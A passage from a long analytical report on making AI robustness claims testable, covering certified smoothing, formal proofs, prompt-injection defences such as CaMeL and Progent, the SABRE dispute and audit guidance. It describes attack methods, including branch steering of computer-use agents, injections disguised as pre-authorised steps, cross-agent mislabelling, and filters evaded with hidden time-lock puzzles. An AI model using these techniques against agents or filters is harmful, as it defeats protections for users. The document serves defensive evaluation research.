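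## Claims that rest on proof or on system design

Testing a system against known attacks can't rule out a better one, but a mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of attacks, including those nobody has tried. A system's design can do the same if it leaves the system no means of doing what the attacker wants. These guarantees often make a claim easier to falsify, but they hold only under certain conditions, and attackers can look for ways around those conditions.

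### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is one way to certify that no change to an image within a stated distance will alter a classifier's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest possible guarantee of its kind for this method.

The method works with any classifier, f. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs f on all the copies and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and a larger standard deviation, σ, means stronger noise.

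The noise drowns out an attacker's much smaller change. If f labels nearly all the noisy copies of a photograph "panda", it must do the same for most noisy copies of a slightly altered photograph, because the two sets of copies look so similar. Let p be the probability that f answers "panda" for a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues showed that an attacker who moves the image by a distance d can, at worst, lower this probability to

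Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies below z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. "Panda" remains the most common answer as long as the result is above one half. The certified radius is therefore

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58, so no change with an L2 norm below 0.58 can alter the answer. Within that limit, an attacker could change 1,000 pixel values by nearly 5 steps each on a 255-step scale, or every colour value in a 224-by-224 photograph by less than half a step.

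The proof holds for any f, including a neural network of any size. But nobody can calculate p exactly for such a network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies and used a lower bound with 99.9% confidence. If f labels 99,000 of the copies "panda", the lower bound is about 98.9% and the radius shrinks to 0.57. Even if f labels all 100,000 copies "panda", the radius can't exceed about 0.95 at this noise level.

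The guarantee reduces accuracy, because f has to work on noisy images. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tested a classifier on photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. It labelled about 67% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and they could certify correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of all the photographs. For a radius of 3.0, the certified share fell to 12% and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 44%. In Jung and Szyller's 2026 tests on small photographs, a smoothed classifier labelled 74% of unaltered images correctly. Another classifier, certified against limited changes to each pixel, labelled 36% correctly. A classifier trained on adversarial images, without a certificate, reached 84%.

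### A counterexample inside the radius

Suppose a critic finds an altered photograph 0.3 away from the original, inside the certified radius of 0.58, and the smoothed classifier no longer answers "panda". Sampling error may explain this in either of two ways. The certificate may be wrong. Each one has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones. Repeating the certification with fresh noise would probably expose the mistake. The classifier's new answer may also be a fluke if it used only 100 noisy copies, and running it with more copies would show this.

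If the counterexample survives both checks, the code, an assumption or the proof is wrong. Jung and Szyller cite earlier work showing that attackers can exploit a program's rounding errors to violate a certificate. An assumption could fail if the finished product compressed each photograph before adding noise, because compression might turn a small change into a larger one. The proof is the least likely to be wrong, because other researchers have published a more general result that implies the theorem.

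Whatever the cause, the counterexample refutes the certificate for this photograph, and the critic doesn't need to find the cause first.

Some attacks can succeed without contradicting the certificate. Cohen and colleagues' program declines to answer when the vote is close, and they point out that an attacker can force this with a change slightly smaller than the radius. The user then gets no answer, even though "panda" is still the most probable one, as the theorem guarantees.

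### What a proof leaves out

Herley and van Oorschot distinguish deductive statements from empirical ones. A deductive statement, such as Pythagoras's theorem, follows with certainty from its axioms, and no observation can contradict it. An empirical statement, such as "all swans are white", is about the world, and the next observation may show it to be false. Deduction alone can't establish anything about the world, because it only derives what the axioms already imply.

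Herley and van Oorschot object to the phrase "provable security" because a proof can show only that a mathematical system has some property, not that users will come to no harm. How well the mathematical system matches the real one is an empirical question. Newton's formula for a falling body, for example, assumes a vacuum, which is close enough to the truth for a brick but not for a feather. They add that a claim of "close enough" is unfalsifiable until someone commits to a test.

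Herley and van Oorschot give an example from SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Researchers attacked a variant that others had proved secure. The proof's model left out differences in how real programs report errors, and the attackers used those differences to recover small pieces of a secret message. Herley and van Oorschot still think such proofs can rule out important classes of attack.

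Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, discusses the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, which is designed partly to stop programs from reading each other's data. Murray and colleagues proved that it keeps information confidential under a given security policy. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof. Four years later, an attack called Spectre violated the guarantee.

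Spectre exploits the way modern processors save time by predicting which way a program will branch and starting work before the outcome is determined. If the prediction depends on a secret, it can cause small timing differences that let an attacker infer the secret. The seL4 proof didn't cover timing, so the theorem remained true, but anyone who had claimed that seL4 keeps secrets confidential on real processors was wrong.

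Adding timing to the proof is difficult. Böhme explains that a rule against guessing at branches that depend on secrets would stop Spectre but not Meltdown, a related attack that exploits the processor's fast temporary memory. The proof would have to cover every other optimisation that can depend on secrets, including any that future processors add. A proof guarantees specific properties within a specific model of the system, if its assumptions hold.

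### Agents that plan before they read

Text has no agreed measure of distance, so smoothing doesn't offer a comparable certificate against prompt injection. Some designers instead base the guarantee on the system around the language model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that careful design may keep an agent secure even if its model is vulnerable.

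CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. As Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a privileged model sees the user's request but no outside material, and writes a complete plan as a program. A quarantined model reads the outside material but can't change the plan. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program.

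Suppose the email assistant works this way, and its user asks it to summarise Anna's latest message and send the summary to Ben. The plan is to fetch the message, have the quarantined model summarise it, and send the result to Ben. If the message contains hidden instructions to forward a contract to a stranger, they may fool the quarantined model. But that model can only return text, and the plan has no step for forwarding a contract. An attacker could still put a false statement in the summary that Ben receives.

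This design has the property that Foerster and colleagues call control flow integrity, which means that an attacker can't change which actions the plan contains, their order or the conditions attached to them. Separating the models doesn't ensure data flow security, which also requires that untrusted material can't affect the values the actions use, such as a recipient's address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels before it uses a tool. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which proposes a similar system called FIDES, describes the idea behind both systems as tracking information so that the planner never bases decisions on untrusted data.

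The labels have to be right from the start. CaMeL trusts the user's request, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that users can be tricked into pasting in somebody else's text. Untrusted text can also be mislabeled when one agent passes it to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an agent that sends material containing an injection to a second agent, which handles email. The first agent treats the material as untrusted, but the second receives it as part of its user input, which CaMeL trusts.

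The CaMeL paper does not claim to prevent misleading text. It also demonstrates two side channels, which leak private information indirectly, and one of them uses errors that an attacker triggers. An attack through misleading text or a side channel would harm the user without contradicting the claim that untrusted text cannot change the plan.

CaMeL also makes an agent less useful. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that an agent using OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of its tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and that CaMeL nearly tripled the amount of text the agent processed. Such drawbacks are common. Most of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested either made the agent considerably less useful or were insecure.

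### Attacks that follow the plan

Planning ahead is harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, because it can't know what will appear. Foerster and colleagues had the privileged model write plans with branches for situations such as a cookie notice or a failed click. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on the AgentDojo tasks.

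Foerster and colleagues tested the design on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it. The protected agent completed 57% of them within five attempts, but only 28% on the first. They highlight the 57%, but acknowledge that it depends on somebody being able to pick out the successful attempt.

The branches also let attackers misdirect the agent, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. Because the plan includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. Control flow integrity still holds, because the agent has followed its plan exactly. The researchers tried two defenses, comparing the screen with the web page's underlying code and using a second model to check the first, but found attacks that got past both.

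This might surprise a user who had read only that the design "provides control flow integrity guarantees against arbitrary instruction injections." The guarantee does limit attackers to steps the plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues argue that this makes some attacks much harder, since redirecting a bank transfer could require several coordinated deceptions tailored to one plan.

### Progent and the limits on tool calls

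*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls without changing how the agent plans. A checker compares every call with a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. One rule might allow the agent to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, but only to Alice.

A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to do whatever a certain email from Alice says. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read other emails and post the summary. One of those other emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.

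The injection may cause the language model to propose a rule that allows this. But a separate program, an SMT solver, uses logic to check whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones didn't. If so, the change needs approval. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically.

Shi and colleagues prove that the set of permitted calls can't grow without approval, a property they call monotonic confinement. If a log showed that an unapproved change had let the agent make a previously forbidden call, it would refute this claim about the running system. But the property doesn't ensure that the permissions are safe. In the example, the legitimate request to post on Slack and the malicious request to forward the inbox both arrive by email and both require new permissions, so security depends on the person or program that approves them.

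Progent's main test results don't show how much protection this guarantee provides. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate (ASR) was 39.9% without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second set of tasks, Progent reduced the ASR from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the system automatically approved every expansion of the rules to simulate a careless user. Monotonic confinement places no real limit on an agent when every expansion is approved, so these results mostly show how well the language model chose the rules. The ASR on AgentDojo was 2.5% with only the initial rules and no later changes, and 0% when a person reviewed the rules and every expansion.

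Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only the permissions a task requires, such as persuading a shopping agent to choose one valid product over another. *ToolFence* (2026) describes attacks that use a permitted tool but change a sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment. Progent's rules can restrict such details, but only if somebody has written the right rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) likewise concludes that the guarantee depends heavily on correct and complete rules.

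How well a defence works also depends on the agent's tools. *INFUSE* (2026) tested adaptations of Progent and CaMeL, the latter simplified, on five models whose agents run commands in a shell, the text interface to an operating system. Neither defence measurably improved security, though the paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. Still, a low attack success rate for an agent with a few well-defined tools may not carry over to one with a command line.

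### The adaptive test of June 2026

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test on Progent, targeting the language model that writes its rules. Their injections presented the malicious action as a harmless, pre-authorised step to try to get it permitted. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, served as both the agent and the rule writer. They paired each of eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications with every available attack goal, and ran the whole test three times.

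| Application | ASR, no defence | ASR, Progent, standard attack | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The task completion figures are for agents under the standard attack. Progent also needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model per task.

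The adaptive attack did worse than the standard attack on average. Narisetty and colleagues suspect this was partly because making the injection sound harmless may have made it less persuasive to the agent. On the banking tasks, the adaptive attack did better by 1.8 points. They dismiss this difference as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than the standard deviation of either result (0.7 and 1.3). An attacker who used the better attack for each application would have averaged 4.8%, slightly above the 4.2% for the standard attack alone.

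The workspace results don't show whether Progent works, because the attack failed there even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues examined a typical case and found that the agent had read the injection and ignored it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) notes that two sets of tests for agents record only whether an attack beat the whole system, not which part stopped it.

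The test also left out attacks that achieve their goal using only permitted tool calls, which are the most likely to expose the design's limits. Narisetty and colleagues propose testing these next. They work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, though they are frank about how little their result establishes.

### Proofs that some filters cannot work

Researchers have also tried to prove that certain defences must fail. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that screens incoming prompts can tell malicious ones from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model.

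The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, with no known shortcut. An attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle, and hides the puzzle in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. This is possible because a prompt can be phrased in many innocent ways, so the choice of phrasing can carry a message. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't have time to solve it.

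The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that the filter has much less computing time than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, since a developer with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model. The proof also requires the model to behave in a particular way, and they concede that the model they construct may be contrived.

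Ball and colleagues extend the result to the case where the model and the attacker share a secret key. Even filters with more computing time then fail, and the proof needs a weaker cryptographic assumption. Another theorem covers filters that check a model's answers, including filters that run for longer than the model, and applies when harm is hard to recognise. If harm is easy to recognise, they say, building such a filter is trivial. Their result is therefore compatible with the success of a simple program that checks responses for a known secret.

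Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't make AI safe with filters that lack access to the model's internal workings. This goes further than the theorems, which prove only that suitable filters don't exist for some models. The theorems refute any promise of a fast filter that would protect every possible model, but they don't show that a particular filter fails on a particular product. A critic of the email assistant's filter would still have to produce a working attack.

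Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that people had regarded as theoretical. This precedent is a good reason to treat the theorems as a warning, but it isn't evidence that today's models can be attacked in this way.

### Testing the restriction instead of the model

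System-level design changes what testers have to look for. Suppose the email assistant's maker adds a checker and claims that the assistant never sends mail outside the company except to addresses the user has approved. The claim covers every injection anyone could write, and one message to an unapproved outside address in the mail server's log would refute it.

Testers can check this claim without finding a clever injection. They replace the language model with a program that tries to send forbidden mail in every way the tools allow, which simulates an attacker who has full control of the model. If the checker stops this program, no choice of words in an email should get past it either. Testers must still look for routes around the checker, such as a calendar invitation that the assistant sends without going through it. Narisetty and colleagues recall three long-standing requirements for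 such a component: the system must consult it every time, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

Searching a list of tools for an unguarded route is a much smaller job than searching all possible text for a successful injection, so failing to find a route is better evidence that none exists than failing to find an injection. But that evidence supports only the claim about unapproved addresses. Whether an attacker can falsify the morning summary, or persuade a tired user to approve the wrong address, depends on how a model or a person responds to words, so testing that still requires adaptive attacks.

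## What a successful attack does to a claim: refutation, repair or redefinition

Suppose the email assistant's maker claims that the assistant never sends mail to an outside address the user hasn't approved, and a tester's log contains a message it sent to such an address. One such message should refute a universal claim. But the maker may answer that the tester used the wrong settings, that the claim never covered this kind of attack, that last night's update fixed the problem, or that "mail" didn't include calendar invitations. Some of these answers could be fair, so somebody has to check them before deciding whether the claim was refuted.

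### What a test result contradicts

Nobody can derive a test result from a claim alone. To predict that the log will show no message to a stranger, a tester also has to assume that the log is accurate, that the checker was running and that the user hadn't approved the address earlier. This is the Duhem–Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A test bears on a claim together with its background assumptions, never on the claim by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* sets out the logic, which looks like this if C is the claim, A the background assumptions and O the predicted observation:

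- If C and A are both true, O will happen.
- O did not happen.
- Therefore C and A are not both true.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't show whether C or A is false. Herley and van Oorschot give the example of a fossil rabbit in Precambrian rock, which people often say would refute evolution. A biologist shown one could first question the dating of the rock or our understanding of how fossils form.

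Software testers have an advantage over the biologist because they can easily check most of their assumptions. If the maker says the checker was switched off, testers can switch it on and resend the email. Checking is harder when only the maker can see the settings, because outsiders then have to rely on the maker's account of what went wrong.

The maker's possible replies have different effects on the original claim:

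| Reply | Effect on the original claim |
|---|---|
| "That attack is out of scope" | Saves it if the claim excluded such attacks before the test |
| "The settings were wrong" | Saves it if the attack fails with the settings the maker had published |
| "We have fixed it" | Concedes that it was false of the version the tester attacked |
| "We meant something narrower" | Replaces it with a new claim, which needs its own test |

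### Repairs that predict something new

Popper thought it wrong to rescue a refuted theory by adding an assumption just for that purpose. The philosopher Imre Lakatos was more lenient, because good scientists do something similar all the time. To predict where a planet will be, astronomers need to know which other bodies are pulling on it as well as Newton's laws. So when a planet strays from its expected path, they look for an unknown body before they reject Newton's laws. Astronomers found Neptune this way in 1846, after Uranus strayed slightly from its predicted orbit.

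Lakatos therefore judged a series of theories, which he called a research programme, rather than single theories. A programme has a "hard core" of central ideas that its supporters refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. It is progressive if each change leads to new predictions and some of them come true. It is degenerating if the changes predict nothing new, or if the new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. It happened in Russia, and Marxists explained why only afterwards.

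The same test works for security patches. Suppose an instruction in a calendar invitation gets past the email assistant's filter. The maker could block that sentence, which would stop the attack but predict nothing about any other. Or the maker could discover that the filter never scanned invitations, extend it to every kind of text the assistant reads, and claim that instructions in invitations now fail as often as those in ordinary messages. That claim could be false, and anyone can test it with invitations the maker has never seen. Similarly, when OpenAI trains its browser agent on attacks the company has found, the training is progressive in Lakatos's sense only if the agent also resists other kinds of attacks.

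Narrowing a claim can be a reasonable response to a counterexample, but it can also exclude cases where the claim was true and eventually leave the claim empty. Lakatos showed this with a conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The conjecture says that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame, with bevelled faces, has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Mathematicians can save the conjecture by restricting it to solids without holes, but this also excludes some solids for which it was true, such as a cube with a square hole drilled through it. If they kept excluding counterexamples, they would end up claiming only that the formula holds for every solid for which it holds. Similarly, a developer who adds an exception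 after each successful attack moves toward claiming only that the model resists every attack except those that work.

Lakatos was lenient towards research programmes, not particular claims. He allowed researchers to keep pursuing an idea after every theory based on it had failed, and he thought that even a degenerating programme might recover. The designers of a broken filter may be right to keep working on it, but a customer who bought it because of the original claim still got a product that didn't do what the maker said.

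### The SABRE case

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) documents a dispute in which a defence's designers tried nearly all of these replies. The defence, SABRE, filtered images and speech recordings to remove adversarial changes before a classifier processed them. Its designers, Diallo and Patras, reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on small colour photographs from 29% to 11%, and a leading security conference accepted their paper.

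The paper's own figures suggested that the attacks weren't working. On speech commands, the classifier's accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under one of the attacks. On one set of images, SABRE appeared to keep about 93% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by half the full scale, which is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey.

Carlini traced the results to the evaluation code. SABRE had a usable gradient, but the code replaced it with a much poorer estimate, so the attack searched in the wrong directions. Correcting one line reduced accuracy under attack to 0% on handwritten digits and colour photographs.

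According to Carlini, the designers accepted this result and added a step that rounded pixel values. The paper hadn't mentioned this step, but they said it had always been part of the defence and was too minor to describe. The rounding code had a bug of its own, which pointed the attack away from the images it was searching for. After Carlini worked around the bug, the attack succeeded on 21% of the digits. A 2017 paper had reported 13% for rounding without SABRE, so the complete defence did worse than rounding alone.

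The attack succeeded every time on the photographs, but Carlini had trained that classifier himself because the designers hadn't supplied one. The designers replied that the fix was incomplete for photographs and needed different settings. This objection was fair because the fault might have been in Carlini's copy, which makes it a clear example of the Duhem–Quine problem. In late May 2024, they released their own trained classifier with about 300 lines of changed code. Carlini reduced its accuracy to 0% the same day, which ruled out his copy as the explanation.

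The designers had told Carlini that rounding was a necessary part of the defence and that they had left it out of the first release by mistake. In June, they released a fourth version without any rounding and said that it matched their original experiments. Carlini points out that these statements can't both be true. When he ran the supplied test unchanged on the photographs, accuracy under attack was 100%, not the 93% in the paper. Changing one setting of the attack reduced it to 4%, which is worse than guessing.

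Carlini was a party to this dispute, and his paper is the source for what the designers said about each break. Their written reply, which he prints in full, concerns only his criticisms of their evaluation. They explain that they used "adaptive attacks" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image, and that they considered attacks designed specifically against SABRE "outside the scope of the paper". Yet their paper described SABRE as almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones, and most readers would have taken "adaptive" in its standard sense.

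SABRE's designers also excluded attacks that don't use gradients. Carlini answers that an attacker with white-box access can ignore the gradient, so a claim about white-box attackers already covers these attacks. He adds that the designers told him privately that SABRE was meant to resist only the attacks in the paper, not future ones. A claim that narrow would describe some past tests rather than the defence.

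One of their explanations did seem to predict something new. They said that attacks made the classifier more accurate because SABRE filters more strongly when it detects more noise. If so, random noise of the same size should also have raised the classifier's accuracy. That would have been easy to check, but they had ruled random noise out of scope as well.

By Lakatos's standard, the revised versions of SABRE were a degenerating series. Each one implied that the classifier would now withstand attack, and each prediction failed. Redefining "adaptive" was worse, because no prediction followed from it. This is one old case, and designers often respond to attacks better. Nearly all the teams whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke accepted the result.

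### Should security research be organised around refutation?

Herley and van Oorschot would see SABRE as typical of a wider problem. They argue that security researchers too often look for confirmation and leave their claims so vague that it is hard to say what would contradict them. Trying to refute a belief can teach researchers a great deal. For years, organisations made people change their passwords regularly, assuming that this would lock out a thief who had an old password. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested that assumption in 2010 and found that many new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones.

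They don't think attackers' ability to adapt excuses the field. Biologists also study opponents that change, such as pathogens, and it is common in unscientific fields to claim that the subject is especially difficult. They also criticise attack papers. An attack shows that something is possible, but researchers often don't say which belief they meant to test, and breaking a system that everyone already thought was insecure teaches people little.

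Herley and van Oorschot would want a robustness paper to list its assumptions and name the result that would prove it wrong, and its authors to spend most of their effort trying to produce that result. An attack paper would have to name the claim it refutes. Getting researchers to do this may be difficult. Herley and van Oorschot describe a workshop whose organisers tried for three years to make authors state their hypotheses explicitly. This had almost no effect, because enforcing the rule would have left the workshop without papers.

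Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, reply that this criticism depends on an outdated picture of science, which they trace to logical empiricism. That movement began between the world wars and treated scientific theories as logical statements to compare with observations. Philosophers had largely abandoned or revised that view by 1970. A refutation can be conclusive only if the claim is a precise logical statement, and useful claims in biology and sociology rarely are. Most are simplified models, which are always wrong somewhere, so the important question is where they work. Popper's criterion also doesn't help researchers design reliable observations, which Spring and colleagues consider a more important problem than whether a claim is falsifiable.

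They recommend explaining phenomena by their mechanisms. In a post on the blog Bentham's Gaze, Spring defines a mechanism as the parts that together produce a phenomenon through their actions and interactions. Researchers who understand a mechanism can predict the effect of changing one of its parts. They can also judge which other systems are likely to behave the same way, which they can't do from a success rate alone. For example, PIGuard, the filter that AutoDojo attacked, recognised the wording of typical injections rather than their effect, so other filters that rely on wording may be vulnerable too.

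Spring and colleagues also want several kinds of evidence, because each has different faults. In one experiment, people chose better passwords when a meter showed them how strong their choice was. But when the same researchers tried the meter on a real, low-value account, it made no noticeable difference. The experiment alone would have been misleading about the meter's effect in ordinary use.

A robustness paper in this style would explain which part of the defence stops an attack and how, then change that part to see whether attacks succeed as predicted. Its authors, or other teams, would repeat the test in several ways. Spring and colleagues distinguish five, which for a prompt injection filter might be:

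- **Repetition:** running the original attacks and code again.
- **Replication:** rebuilding the attacks and code from the published description, then running the same test.
- **Variation:** changing one thing on purpose, such as the model behind the filter.
- **Reproduction:** running a similar test in a similar setting, such as another company's email assistant.
- **Corroboration:** looking for the same result by different means, such as a contest instead of an automated attack.

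No single study is likely to do all of this, and Spring considers it unfair to demand every kind of reproducibility at once.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Herley and van Oorschot also discuss the Duhem–Quine problem, and both papers warn security researchers against envying physics. Carlini's work on SABRE satisfies both sides. His explanation of why the original attack had failed implied that a corrected attack would succeed, which could have turned out to be false. Spring and colleagues are right that a refutation is rarely as final as Herley and van Oorschot suggest, since it took a second attack, on the designers' own classifier, to rule out Carlini's copy as the problem. But their objection is weakest against a precise claim like "no message goes to an unapproved address", which a single observation can contradict. It applies better to a claim that a filter makes an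 assistant safer, where the useful answer explains when the filter helps.

Böhme starts from the assumption that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. At a hacking contest in 2024, one person broke into all four major web browsers, despite decades of defensive research. Böhme concludes that researchers should stop presenting a defence as effective in general because it did well in an evaluation. They should instead work in a loop, an idea he takes from Popper and from Lakatos's work on mathematics:

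1. Build a defence for a system.
2. Find an attack that succeeds despite the defence.
3. Fix the system, work out why the defence missed the attack, and change the defence so that it handles the most general version of that attack.
4. Look for the next attack.

When an attack succeeds against software with a mathematical proof of security, Böhme has researchers first correct the proof's assumptions or definitions until the analysis detects the flaw in the unchanged program. They then fix the program, prove it secure again and attack it again. The email assistant's maker could similarly check that its tests detect the calendar invitation attack on the old version before it releases a patch. Otherwise, a clean result on the new version might only mean that the tests can't detect the attack.

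Böhme offers some evidence that such a cycle can make attacks harder. For several years, people bypassed the restrictions on each new iPhone within weeks of its release. By 2022, access to the phone's core software, which had once been enough to bypass them, was only a starting point. Two researchers who had just succeeded told a beginner hoping to learn that it was "already too late".

The third step is the hard one when the system is a language model. A programmer who finds one memory error can often describe the whole class it belongs to and rule that class out. Nobody can define the class that a persuasive email belongs to as clearly, so a developer may fix a much narrower class than they think. The loop stops when nobody can find another attack, but that may only mean the searchers weren't good enough.

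Böhme would have designers treat each successful attack as information about what their defence can't do. A robustness paper that followed this approach would report each successful attack, why the defence missed it, how general the repair was and what broke next. SABRE went through several rounds of attack and repair, but its designers presented each new version as the defence they had already published.

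### When the system changes

AI companies update their models and filters often, so a test result may describe a system that no longer exists. Herley and van Oorschot note that findings about a web browser may not hold for next month's version. They also note that the atomic structure of elements has changed less in ten million years than computer systems have in ten.

Spring and colleagues still see a point in testing, because a short-lived result can be useful if it is quick to produce. For example, an automated system can run a piece of malicious software in isolation, record which internet addresses it contacts and add them to a blocklist, perhaps within 15 minutes. The attackers may soon move to other addresses, but the test was worth running because it took so little time. By the same reasoning, a developer could run an automated attack on every release of an email assistant. A month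 of work by a skilled team is harder to justify if the company replaces the model a week later.

Whether an old test still applies to a new version depends on which parts have changed, and an explanation of how the defence works is most useful for judging this. If an ordinary program blocks mail to unapproved addresses, replacing the language model shouldn't affect that protection, because the program never relied on the model's judgement. Adding a file-sharing tool might affect it, since the tool could create a route around the program. A claim that the assistant ignores hidden instructions depends on the model itself, so a new model needs a new test even if the product's name stays the same.

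Rerunning an attack that broke the last version is an easy way to test the new one. If the attack still works, a claim that the new version resists such attacks is false. Developers should keep old attacks because a later update can undo an earlier fix. But if the old attacks fail, the new version has only withstood a static attack set.

A robustness claim about a system doesn't automatically apply to a patched version. If the attack was within the claim's scope, the claim was false of the original version, and nobody has yet tested it on the patched one. A patch can also introduce new faults. SABRE's second version contained a bug that the first didn't have, and its fourth left the digit classifier with 10% accuracy on unaltered images, which is no better than guessing.

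Carlini argues that a research paper's code should match its experiments, and that its authors shouldn't make major changes to the code afterwards. Product developers can't follow that rule, because leaving a known vulnerability unpatched would harm their users. But they can number each version, withdraw the refuted claim, and make a new claim about the patched version once people have attacked it. They can also keep the broken version available for testers to check whether the patch stopped the attack or only stopped the test from detecting it.

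## What a testable robustness claim should contain

Researchers and governments have published several lists of what a good robustness test needs. Together, the lists contain most of what the email assistant's maker would need to turn "resists prompt injection" into a falsifiable claim.

### Advice from researchers

The oldest of these lists is the checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 for defences of image classifiers. They ask designers to state a precise threat model, test the complete defence against adaptive attacks, report accuracy without an attack, and release the code and the trained model. Releasing the code and model makes a claim faster to refute, because testers don't have to rebuild the defence. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as attacking them. The first item on the checklist is a warning not to follow it mindlessly,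 since designers who have read a list of old mistakes will make new ones.

Nasr and colleagues updated this advice for language models. They warn that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public lists are often among the easiest to break. They also say that a defence should survive automated attacks, but that this isn't enough to consider it robust. They ask companies to give human attackers the details of every defence in the system. They say academics who propose a defence should spend time trying to break it by hand, because they are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

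Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, compare only quantities that are worth comparing, check that the harmful requests really are harmful, and report the judge's errors for each system and attack. They found that published papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the accompanying code. Fixing such problems later usually requires detailed records, so testers should save every attempt as well as the final percentage.

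### A study of robustness audits

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues list 44 requirements for auditing a robustness claim in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (October 2026). They count a statement as a robustness claim only if it includes criteria for acceptable behaviour. They drew 43 of the requirements from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable.

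Several requirements would help the email assistant's customer. Auditors should justify anything they leave out, state what they weren't allowed to inspect, and disclose who chose and paid them. If limited time or money reduces the testing, they should narrow their conclusion accordingly. The 44th requirement, which came from the practitioners' comments, covers parts that other companies supply. A small company probably rents the model inside its email assistant, and the supplier could change that model without the company knowing.

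The survey only weakly supports the list. Only 8% of the people invited replied, 40% of those counted had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits. The list also has a serious gap, because none of its 44 items explicitly requires auditors to study the defence and adapt their attacks to it. Owotogbe and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned practitioners and interviews or surveys, and papers about breaking defences seldom mention either, which may explain the gap.

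### Official guidance

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sets out five steps for developers: stating what their safeguards must achieve, describing the safeguards, collecting evidence, planning regular reassessments, and deciding whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. For the first step, a developer might turn a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks into the requirement that safeguards must prevent such use. Taken literally, that is a universal claim, which one successful user would refute. UK AISI suggests that the developer also specify which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

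*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which UK AISI wrote with several collaborators, quantifies such a requirement. In its example, a hypothetical developer has a red team try to get a model to fulfil a representative set of harmful requests. For each team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. It adjusts these curves for measures such as account bans, then uses a model of misuse to estimate how much the safeguards discourage real attackers. According to UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the purpose is to connect test results to decisions about releasing a model.

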